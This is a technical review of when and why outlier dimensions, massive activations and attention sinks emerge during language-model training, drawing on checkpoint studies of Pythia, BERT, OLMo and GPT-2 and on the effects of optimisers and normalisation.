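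Kaul and colleagues in effect ran this test on models they trained themselves, by reporting the first token separately. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, mean kurtosis was 515 at the first token and 141 at the others. At 1.4 billion parameters, it was 1,657 and 352. Sinks at later tokens are unlikely to explain the high kurtosis there. Kurtosis cannot exceed the model's width, which is 768 in a standard GPT-2 of the smaller size, so even if every sink reached that maximum, sinks would have to make up at least 18% of layer-and-token pairs to bring the average up to 141.

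A different test, used by He, Noci and colleagues, measures the similarity between tokens as the average dot product of different tokens' vectors, divided by the vectors' average squared length. If one channel is 100 at every token and the other 1,023 have size 1 with random signs, the similarity is 10,000 / 11,023, or about 0.91. If the large value occurs only at a sink token, the similarity is close to zero. In their model with 1.2 billion parameters, layer 2 reached a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity above 0.8 at similar training steps. One sink token could not have produced such a high similarity, so layer 2 seems to have had a real outlier dimension.

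### Outlier weights in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues knew of no public checkpoints from BERT's pretraining, so they trained a BERT-medium model with 8 layers and 512 channels on a corpus of books, saving it every 2,000 steps. The LayerNorm scales and biases began to diverge from their initial values after about 50,000 steps. By the end, channel 417's scale and bias were both more than three standard deviations from the mean. The published BERT-medium has two such channels, 400 and 427.

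The 50,000-step date is when the weights began to spread out, and channel 417 could have first met the criterion much later. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the learning-rate warmup ended at about the same time. With a shorter warmup, the weights might therefore have begun to spread out earlier.

They examined a larger model, BERT-base, using seed 1, one of the five public MultiBERT runs with intermediate checkpoints. These runs have checkpoints every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 and every 100,000 steps from there to 2 million. Seed 1 had the same two outlier dimensions, 218 and 674, at all its checkpoints. This cannot include step 0, where the weights of all channels are still equal, so the earliest checkpoint where it can apply is step 20,000. With the original BERT's batches of 256 sequences of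 512 tokens, that is about 2.6 billion tokens. The outliers could have formed at any point before then.

The model came to depend on these channels later. Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then removed the outlier weights. Removing channel 218 clearly reduced accuracy only after step 80,000. Removing channel 674 alone had no such effect at that stage, and they suggest it became important after much more training. Their definition of an outlier requires that removing it hurt performance, so it can give a later date than a definition based on size, even for the same channel.

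Fine-tuning doesn't seem to change which channels are outliers either. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned several models on different tasks with four random seeds each. GPT-2 and RoBERTa both had dimensions that qualified as outliers in every task and seed. Only four outlier dimensions appeared across all the Pythia-70M runs, compared with 62 for BERT. These seeds vary only the fine-tuning, whereas separate pretraining runs generally produce outliers in different channels.

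### Last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B

The most detailed dates come from Macocco and colleagues, who counted last-layer outlier dimensions at 15 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They recorded activations only at the last token of each text fragment, so a sink at the first token could not affect the count. They also measured next-token accuracy with and without the outlier dimensions.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Outlier dimensions | Also in the final set | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
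|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 33.6 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 134.2 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

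The paper reports that a significant number of outlier dimensions appear at around steps 3,000 to 4,000. The count passes half its final value earlier, between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and stays above that level at every later checkpoint measured.

The same table shows that the channels became fixed much later. Only 12 of the 42 outlier dimensions at step 5,000 are in the final set, which is far more than the 0.3 expected by chance but means that most early outliers were temporary. Half of the final set is not in place until sometime between steps 16,000 and 64,000. In the same interval, the accuracy lost by removing the outliers passes half of its final value of 8.7 points. Onset is therefore at about 5 billion tokens if defined as the point when many outlier dimensions exist, and between 34 and 134 billion if defined as the point when half of the final set is in place.

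Their function helps explain why removing them becomes more harmful. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token by multiplying every last-layer channel by a token-specific weight and summing the results. In the finished Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit for "the", which multiplies its odds by roughly 150. They do this even when another word is correct, so the other 5,084 channels then have to outweigh them. When the team set those 5,084 channels to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and was still right 4.7% of the time.

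At step 500, the model had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference to accuracy. Yet the model already favoured frequent words. It predicted only 667 different tokens across all the fragments and chose "the", "and", "of" and a few others too often. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the model first learned to predict frequent words by other means and later relied on outlier dimensions instead.

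These dates come from a single run. The team also looked at OLMo2-13B, but its first available checkpoint already shows the final behaviour. Last-layer outliers were linked with frequent words in only five of the eight finished models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy. In Stable-12B, removing them lowered accuracy by 19 points, although those dimensions favoured no particular token.

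In the final LayerNorm of Pythia-12B, 16 of the 36 outlier dimensions have a scale more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 20 have a bias that far from the mean. A weight criterion that required both would miss at least 20 of the 36.

### Rise and decline in other training runs

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) surveyed Pythia models from 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. At every size, the distribution of residual-stream values changed from roughly normal to heavy-tailed within the first few thousand steps. The outliers in the 125-million-parameter model appeared to stabilise by about step 40,000.

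This survey probably shows when massive activations form more than when outlier dimensions do, because it tracked the largest absolute value in a batch, which one token can determine. The depth profile fits that reading, since the maximum was low in the first blocks, reached its full size by blocks 2 to 3, and fell again near the output. During training, the maximum rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. It peaked later in the larger model.

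The MLP weights became heavy-tailed within a few thousand steps and the query, key and value weights at about step 20,000, while the attention output weights stayed roughly normal. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) measured the excess kurtosis of weights at 16 checkpoints and found that it rose from 1.2 to 27.9, peaking at step 87,000 and then falling sharply. Because the weights followed different schedules, the step at which they became heavy-tailed is a poor substitute for the step at which outlier activations appeared.

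*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) is better designed for studying outlier dimensions. It trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and measured average channel magnitudes on the same 500,000 tokens throughout training. Outlier channels appeared early and quickly became numerous, then their share of each layer declined and levelled off. The count in Pythia-12B's last layer fell similarly, from 42 to 21, before rising to 36 late in training.

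The same study found that outlier channels have average values far from zero. Their values are shifted but not more spread out, so they resemble a constant added at every token. The similarity test above detects these channels because the shift gives all token vectors a shared component.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* shows drifting spikes at step 400 of low-precision training and fixed hot channels at step 15,000, so the change from one to the other can be dated only roughly. He, Noci and colleagues report an average kurtosis above 600 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 6 billion tokens. That kurtosis includes the sink tokens, so large values of some kind had formed by then, but not necessarily outlier dimensions.

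### Token frequency as a cause

Puccetti and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions arise because word frequencies are very uneven. In BERT-base, the magnitude of the hidden state in the two outlier dimensions correlated with how often the input token appeared in the training data. The correlation was much weaker in random channels.

To test whether token frequency was the cause, the team trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights. They trained the first on ordinary text with a separator token after each sentence, and the second on text with about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, which made the frequencies more even.

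| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | After removing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| More even frequencies | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The model trained on more even frequencies barely depended on its outliers, which supports the hypothesis. But it still developed two, channels 353 and 362, so the experiment is better evidence about how much a model depends on outliers than about how they form. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the altered text also made the whole model worse, which could explain part of the difference.

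The separator result is harder to explain by token frequency. The separator is one of the most common tokens, yet making it rarer left the model with a much more damaging outlier. The team attributes this to the model having only one effective outlier and relying on it more heavily.

Evidence from non-language models is also mixed. The team found outliers in an image model, which has no word frequencies, but none in a protein model or an audio model. They attribute the absence to those two models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

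Removing the outlier dimensions makes BERT predict frequent words more often, but makes Pythia-12B predict them less often. The outliers are related to word frequency in both models, but evidently not through the same mechanism.

### Adam's per-coordinate scaling as a cause

The other explanation starts from a symmetry. If you rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes the same function, so individual channels should have no special role. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why trained models break this symmetry and tentatively attributes it to the Adam optimiser. The paper also tests layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic, and confidently rules out both.

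Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 4). Plain gradient descent, or SGD, changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD makes the same move as before, but Adam now moves only along the new first axis, which is a ratio of 3 to 4 in the old coordinates. Adam's result therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirmed this numerically. A rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, but changed the result of gradient descent only by rounding error.

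This explains how Adam can treat channels differently, but not why a few of them grow so large. The evidence on that question is experimental. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with several optimisers, including OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into random coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the update back.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
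| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Undertraining cannot explain these differences. The model trained using SGD with momentum has the lowest perplexity in the table and almost no outliers, and OrthoAdam roughly matches Adam's perplexity.

Adam is not the only factor, however. All five models had a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing, and a normalisation with one scale for all channels. When Kaul and colleagues gave each channel its own scale again, as most models do, kurtosis with OrthoAdam was 381 under RMSNorm and 188 under LayerNorm. Per-channel scales themselves break the rotation symmetry, so rotating the gradients cannot fully restore it. In a small Llama-style model with the ordinary softmax, kurtosis outside the first token was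 170 with both OrthoAdam and Adam.

He, Noci and colleagues likewise found that both the optimiser and the architecture affect outliers. Outliers appeared with every type of normalisation they tried, even one with no learned parameters. They greatly reduced the outliers by removing the standard normalisation layers and adding other measures to keep training stable. When they kept the normalisation but switched from Adam to SOAP, an optimiser that works in learned rotated coordinates, the kurtosis of a 125-million-parameter model fell from 61.4 to 5.1 and its perplexity improved slightly.

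Based on such results, *S2D* (2026) calls extreme magnitudes mainly optimisation artefacts. This is consistent with Pythia-12B losing 8.7 points when its outlier dimensions are removed, because a finished model can rely on channels that an equally good model, trained with another optimiser, would never have developed.

### What each cause predicts about timing

If token frequency causes outlier dimensions, they should appear once the model has learned which words are common. More even frequencies should delay or prevent them, and the choice of optimiser should make little difference. Pythia-12B does learn word frequencies first, but its outlier dimensions form later than the simplest version of this account predicts. The model already assigns common words higher probability at step 500, yet it has only seven outlier dimensions at step 2,000. Something other than learning word frequencies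 must determine when these dimensions grow.

If Adam's scaling is responsible, when outliers form should depend more on the learning rate and the number of updates than on the amount of text. Conjecture found that gradients had much lighter tails than activations, and inferred that outliers build up over many steps rather than arising from a single large update. He, Noci and colleagues found weaker outliers at lower learning rates. The timing also fits, since Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, shortly before the count climbs, and the BERT-medium weights diverged when that model's warmup ended. But each of these runs used only one learning-rate schedule, so the match could be a coincidence. Training the same model with two warmup lengths would test this directly.

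The two causes could also work together. A preference for common words is useful at every token, so training favours adding a constant component to every vector. Adam could then concentrate that component in a few channels. If so, a model trained with a rotated optimiser should develop the component at the usual time but no outlier dimensions.

Existing checkpoints allow a partial test. The average of the last-layer vectors over many texts gives the constant component, and its length doesn't depend on how it is spread across channels. If that length rises by step 500 in Pythia-12B, while the number of outlier dimensions rises only after step 2,000, then the component formed before it became concentrated in a few channels. If both rise together after step 2,000, the early preference for common words must have had another source.

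## Whether the three appear together or separately

The most developed case for a single event comes from Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They connect attention sinks with "compression valleys", which are middle layers where the token vectors lie along very few directions, and they attribute both to massive activations. Their argument has four premises:

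1. In finished models, the first token's norm (the length of its vector), the sink rate and the matrix entropy all change at about the same layer.
2. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, all three changes emerge at about the same training step.
3. A first token with a large enough norm must lower the entropy, as a matter of algebra.
4. Removing the massive activation from a finished model raises the entropy again and removes the sinks.

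If all four hold, a single change in the first token's vector could explain everything else. However, the argument's third phenomenon is low entropy, not outlier dimensions, so at most it shows that sinks and massive activations arise together.

### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Take the token vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … describe how the total squared length of the rows divides among perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the most that any one direction can hold. The matrix entropy is

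H = −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j = σ_j² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For 128 vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, every share p_j is 1/128 and the entropy is 7 bits. The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie on one line.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine of the angle between the first token and each other token, weighted by squared length. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is

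σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof is short. Since σ₁² is the largest total that any direction holds, it is at least the total held by the first token's own direction. Along that direction the first token contributes M and the others contribute αR. Dividing by the total squared length gives a lower limit on the largest share:

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, the first with a norm of 100 and the others with a norm of 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 127. Even if α is zero, one direction holds at least 10,000 / 10,127, or 98.7%, of the squared singular-value mass. The remainder, at most 1.3%, cannot add much entropy however evenly it is spread. The table gives the limits for other norms.

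| First token's norm, relative to each other token | Smallest possible share of the top direction | Largest possible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.9 |
| 30 | 88% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 0.2 |

The fall in entropy therefore follows from the growth of the norm and is not independent evidence. A plot in which the norm rises, the entropy falls and the sink rate rises contains two findings, the rise in the norm and the rise in the sink rate, because the theorem does not cover the sink rate.

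The entropy also depends on the length of the text. The first token outweighs all the others combined once its relative norm passes the square root of their number, or about 11 in a 128-token text and 32 in a 1,024-token text. If the norm grows gradually, the entropy will fall at a later checkpoint on long texts than on short ones.

Low entropy does not imply a massive activation either, because an outlier dimension can lower the entropy by itself. For example, if every token has a value of 100 in the same channel and values of about 1 in 1,023 others, one direction holds at least 91% of the mass although no token has a larger norm than the rest. In Pythia 410M, however, the massive activation seems to be responsible for the low entropy. On 100 text samples, the theorem's limits nearly matched the measured values in the layers with massive activations, and αR was small compared with M.

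### The evidence that the changes coincide

The evidence on depth comes mainly from six finished models, which the team ran on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with the entropy and 0.58 with the sink rate. These correlations are across the layers of a finished model, so they don't show how the quantities change during training. For each quantity, the team calculated the change from one layer to the next. They compared each change in the norm with the change in the sink rate one layer later, because attention heads take the output of earlier layers as input.

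One shared jump can produce a high correlation of this kind. If two curves over 24 layers are nearly flat except for a large jump at the same layer, their changes correlate almost perfectly, even if the small changes elsewhere are unrelated. The value of 0.58 may understate how well the jumps line up, because Llama-3-8B lowers it. The first token in that model is very large at almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

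The team measured Pythia models at training steps 1, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 143,000. They report that in the 410M and 6.9B models the three quantities emerge together around step 1,000 and then stay synchronised. They measured no checkpoint between steps 1 and 1,000, so the plots cannot show which of the three changed first.

The measurement has two other weaknesses. It uses a single prompt, a word problem about ducks, although the team found that sink rates vary between prompts. It also records the first token's raw norm, whereas the theorem depends on that norm relative to the other tokens' norms. In Gemma 7B, for example, the first token already has a large norm when it leaves the embedding layer, and the gap arises because the other tokens' norms shrink.

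Experiments that remove massive activations give more direct evidence. In LLaMA3 8B, the team deleted only the first MLP's contribution to the first token. The sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The first token's norm never exceeded twice that of other tokens, whereas in the intact model it was about a hundred times as large.

The results were less clear in other models. Pythia 410M builds its massive activation in more than one stage, and the team had to delete MLP contributions at layer 0 and at layers 5 to 7 to remove the compression entirely. They also report cases in which sinks persisted after the compression was gone. As they lowered a cap on the largest value in Pythia 410M, the sinks weakened overall, but less predictably than entropy increased.

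Deleting part of a finished model shows what the model depends on, but not which part formed first. Heads that learned to attend to a large vector will fail without it, even if they attended to the same token before the vector grew. The deletion also changes both the direction and the length of the first token's vector, so either change could cause the loss of sinks.

### The forward account: a large norm makes a fixed key

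Explanations of how sinks and massive activations are connected differ mainly in which causes the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, sets out an account in which massive activations cause sinks by giving attention heads something constant to attend to.

The account begins in an early MLP block. For a channel with massive activations, the block's output is approximately

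output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed trigger direction and λ is a very large constant. If a vector's component along s doubles, the output quadruples. The affected channels in a model share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and training can shape that function to push almost any token towards s. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later in the text.

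Normalisation turns the result into a near-constant vector. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, where two are large and the other 4,094 have a magnitude of 1.

| The two large channels | Their values after RMSNorm | Their share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 18.9 and 9.4 | 11% |
| 200 and 100 | 55.0 and 27.5 | 92% |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 57.2 and 28.6 | 99.9% |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | 57.2 and 28.6 | Over 99.99% |

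In the bottom two rows, two channels almost entirely determine the normalised vector. The key computed from that vector is therefore almost the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that score highly against it. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between tokens with massive activations varied before the block that creates those activations and was close to 1 after it.

This account suggests that the massive activation should grow before the sink forms. In the table, most of the change happens between the first two rows, so a sink could form when the largest value is only about a hundred times the ordinary ones. A study that uses the usual threshold of about 1,000 times could therefore record the massive activation after the sink, even if the account is correct.

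### The backward account: the sink collects gradients

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) start from an objection to the forward account, asking why training would make a vector so large if normalisation removes most of its size before a block reads it. They explain this through backpropagation, the backward pass that calculates how each part of the model should change to reduce the loss.

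If g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output for token t, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token s is

gradient at v(s) = Σ a(t, s) g(t), summed over all t from s onwards

Attention weights scale the values in the forward pass and the gradients to those values in the backward pass. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.5 and some other early token a weight of 0.0005. With the same gradients g(t), the sink's value vector receives a gradient 1,000 times as large as the other token's. The paper calls this concentration a gradient sink.

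In whole models, Chen and colleagues divided the size of the gradient at the first token by its average size over the next 31 tokens, measuring both at the normalised input to attention. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in public ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the excess gradient came through the value vectors, and some came through the keys. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query.

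A large norm reduces the gradient that passes further back. By the chain rule, RMSNorm's division by the root-mean-square applies on the way back too:

largest possible gain = (largest learned scale) / (root-mean-square of the vector)

If a token's root-mean-square is 50 times larger, the upper bound on the gradient it can pass back is 50 times smaller. In the team's measurements, the tokens with the largest norms had the largest gradients inside the attention block, but those gradients also shrank the most as they left it, so the gradient in the residual stream hardly changed.

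On this account the sink comes first, then the gradient concentration, then the massive activation. The mathematics proves that a large norm would damp the gradient, but not that gradient concentration makes the norm grow, because gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly favour small gradients. Evidence for that link therefore has to come from experiment.

The team tested it by changing how gradients reach the value vectors. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

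φ = r / (r + C), where r is the squared length of v

C is a learned constant. Sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, so the change affects them most. If r is one hundredth of C, only 1% to 3% of the gradient gets through, depending on its direction, but nearly all of it gets through if r is 100 times C.

V-scale shrinks small value vectors, so it changes the forward pass as well as the gradient. The team therefore trained a second version of a 0.3-billion-parameter model in which only the gradient changes. In both versions, most of the sinks remained, but the first token's norm and the MLP outputs that enlarge it fell clearly. With full V-scale, the median gradient ratio dropped from about 40 to 5.6.

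The gradient-only version is the best evidence for the backward account because it leaves the model's forward computation unchanged for any given weights. It also shows that strong sinks can form without massive activations of the usual size. But it alters the gradient at every small value vector, so the model no longer trains on the true gradient and could have learned something else that made large norms unnecessary. The team compared sinks and norms only in finished models, so the comparison does not show the order in which they appeared.

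### Training runs that separate sinks from massive activations

If sinks and massive activations were one phenomenon, changes to a model should raise or lower both. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the largest activation, which the paper calls the spike.

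| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
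| One learned gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One learned gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one large channel cannot shrink the others. This removes the step that the forward account relies on, yet the model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the baseline. Its heads evidently singled out the first token in another way. The forward account may still describe how sinks work in ordinary models, but massive activations are not necessary for sinks.

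The last row shows the opposite separation. When the model was trained to predict only tokens with at least about a thousand tokens of context, its largest activation grew tenfold and most of its sinks disappeared. Neither account easily explains this result, since a very large norm should have given the heads an excellent fixed key, and fewer sinks should have collected less gradient and so produced a smaller norm. The team proposes that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, which is less useful when every prediction has a long context. That may explain the missing sinks, but not the larger activation.

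The forward account better fits the run without weight decay. Once two channels dominate the normalised vector, making them three times larger barely changes the key, so there is no reason to expect more sinks. The larger activation also fits the balance that McClendon and colleagues describe, in which weight decay limits the weights that produce the activation.

Sun and colleagues say that the size of massive activations varies largely independently of the sink ratio, but their own learning-rate runs don't fit that description so well.

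| Peak learning rate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

The sink ratio and the largest activation rise and fall almost together, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Both also rise as attention heads get larger. When each head had 8 dimensions instead of 128, the sink ratio was 4.1% and the largest activation was 291. Many settings affect both, but a few affect one much more than the other, which shows that the two are not necessarily connected.

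OLMo-2's normalisation makes fixed activation thresholds harder to reach. In the two designs in the table closest to OLMo-2's, the largest activation fell by 86% and 98%, but nearly all the sinks remained. A study of OLMo-2 alone might therefore conclude that sinks and massive activations arise separately, even though the same measurement in Pythia would show them arising together.

### Models followed through training

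All of these comparisons are between finished models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* instead tracks attention sinks during training, first in a very small model and then in OLMo-7B. It also tracks unusually small value vectors at the sink token ("value-state drains") and unusually large residual-stream norms at the same token ("residual-state peaks").

The small model learns to predict characters. Every sequence begins with a start token, and most characters depend only on the one before. But the character after any of three trigger characters is a copy of the one before the trigger. In the trained one-layer model, the MLP handles the ordinary transitions and the single attention head handles the copying. At an ordinary character, where no copying is needed, the head attends to the start token, whose value vector is very small.

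The paper argues that sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other. When a head has nothing useful to add, it does the least harm by attending to a token with a small value vector. The more often it does this, the more it helps to shrink that vector further. The process ends in a stable phase where the start token's attention score is almost the same from every other token.

In this account, large norms come from the interaction of this process with the Adam optimiser, and they vanished when training used plain gradient descent. Replacing the softmax with ReLU removed all three phenomena. The account implies that the sink and the shrinking value vector should be under way before the norm becomes large. This is the same order as in the backward account, but for a different reason.

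The authors compared four predictions with OLMo-7B's checkpoints:

| Quantity at the sink token | Theory of the small model | Small-model experiments | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead in attention score grows with the logarithm of the step | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks steadily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its residual-stream norm grows linearly | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
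| Other tokens give it nearly equal attention scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The match supports the idea that the small model captures some of how large models behave. It is weaker evidence about the order of appearance, because sink growth is the one inconclusive result for OLMo-7B and the theory does not derive the growth of the norm.

Because their growth laws differ, the sink and the norm can also appear to start at different times when they start together, depending on how onset is defined. Suppose that in a run of 143,000 steps, the sink's lead grows with the logarithm of the step and the norm grows in proportion to the step, both from the beginning. The lead reaches half its final value at about step 380, and the norm does so at step 71,500. If onset is defined as reaching half the final value, the sink appears to come first, although the two began together. The norm in OLMo-7B may also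 behave differently from Pythia's, since the max-to-median ratio in Pythia's middle layers rose roughly logarithmically.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* is closer to a controlled test on a public architecture. Its authors trained Pythia-410M's design twice, once normally and once with a learned gate that can shrink the output of each attention head. In the ungated model, attention to the first token and the relative size of its value gradient both rose during training in the middle and later layers. The gate held both down. At the end of training, the paper gives these values:

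| Measure | Without gate | With gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 | 6.5-fold |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 | 4.5-fold |
| Massive-activation measure | 320 | 67 | 4.7-fold |

The paper concludes that the three signatures emerge together and that gating suppresses them jointly. The evidence is stronger for attention and gradients than for large norms, because the main comparison shows attention and gradients at several checkpoints but the first token's relative norm only at the last one.

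A joint reduction also fits several explanations, because the gate has two effects. It gives heads another way to add nothing, which reduces the need for sinks, and it cuts the gradient that reaches the first token's value vector. In a separate gated model with about a billion parameters, recalculating that gradient without the gate, while holding the attention weights fixed, made it much larger. The gate would therefore damp the gradient even if the sink stayed at full strength. Either effect could explain the smaller massive activation. The model with a single gate per token, in the earlier table of 7-billion-parameter runs, is more informative because its largest activation fell by 92% while two thirds of its sinks remained.

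### What the checkpoint spacing allows

Pythia's published checkpoints show only that sinks and massive activations both emerge early and within about a thousand steps of each other. This timing fits the forward account, the backward account and a common cause. It also fits a loop in which a weak sink and a slightly enlarged norm strengthen each other, since that could happen well within a thousand steps.

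The evidence on whether outlier dimensions form before or after sinks is somewhat clearer. Pythia-12B had only one last-layer outlier dimension at step 1,000, and the count passed half its final value between steps 2,000 and 3,000. If sinks form as early in the 12B model as in the 6.9B model, most of these dimensions appear at least 1,000 steps after the sinks. All Pythia sizes see the training data in the same order, so data order cannot explain the lag. The comparison is imperfect because it covers sinks throughout the network but outlier dimensions only in the final layer, and those in the middle layers could form sooner.

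Massive activations and outlier dimensions may also share a dependence on the optimiser, even if they form at different steps, in different channels and at different tokens. Switching from Adam to plain gradient descent removed the large norms in the small character model, and SGD nearly eliminated outlier dimensions in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Sinks depend more on the softmax.

A better test of attention sinks and massive activations could begin without new training. Pythia has nine public checkpoints between steps 1 and 1,000 that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not use, and the dense re-run of Pythia-160M has one every 50 steps from step 100. At each checkpoint, a researcher could record the average attention to the first token, and that token's norm and value gradient relative to those of other tokens. Measuring the gradient requires only a backward pass over a batch of text.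 Chen and colleagues measured it in public models with 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, but warn that such gradients are only diagnostic because they differ from those of the original training run. The order of Pythia's training data is public, so the researcher could use the batch the model saw next.

If the norm clearly rises first, that would count against the backward account, and if attention rises first, that would count against the forward account. Neither result would prove a cause, because one change can precede another without causing it. A stronger test would repeat the gradient-only experiment with frequent checkpoints and compare when the sinks form. If sinks need a large norm to start, they should form later, or in a different way, in the run where massive activations stay small. If sinks come first and the norm grows in response, their timing should hardly change.

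## Which per-layer statistics could give early warning

A statistic that reliably changed before an attention sink or massive activation formed would let a training team save checkpoints more often around the change or protect the affected channels sooner. There is little evidence for such a statistic. Public checkpoints don't yet show whether sinks or massive activations form first, and most other candidate statistics have no published lead time.

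### What counts as early detection

To give early warning, a signal must meet its criterion at an earlier checkpoint than the phenomenon meets its own. It must also rarely go off when the phenomenon doesn't follow. Without this second condition, an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run would count as early warning. The invented example below has ten runs that develop a sink by step 1,000 and ten that never do.

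| Alarm | Runs with a sink | Usual step of the alarm | Runs without a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes off in 10 of 10 | 1 | Goes off in 10 of 10 |
| B | Goes off in 9 of 10 | 512 | Goes off in 1 of 10 |
| C | Goes off in 10 of 10 | 1,000 | Goes off in 0 of 10 |

Alarm B is the only useful warning of the three, although it misses one sink and raises one false alarm. Alarm A carries no information, and alarm C only confirms a sink that already exists. The threshold has to be chosen before anyone looks at the runs, because one chosen afterwards can make almost any rising curve look like an early warning.

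A lower threshold on the same statistic doesn't add much either. A head's average attention to the first token must pass 0.1 before 0.3 (unless it jumps past both between checkpoints), but passing 0.1 is a warning only if most heads that do so go on to reach 0.3. That isn't safe to assume, because more than 80% of heads in Gu and colleagues' default small model finished training without a sink on the first token.

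### Tracing a known head backwards

Many studies of training start from a component that matters in the finished model and trace it back through earlier checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is an example that uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is Mary. Early in training, Pythia models tend to choose the repeated name, John. Pythia-160M's accuracy at choosing between the two names falls to about 32% at step 2,000 and then recovers.

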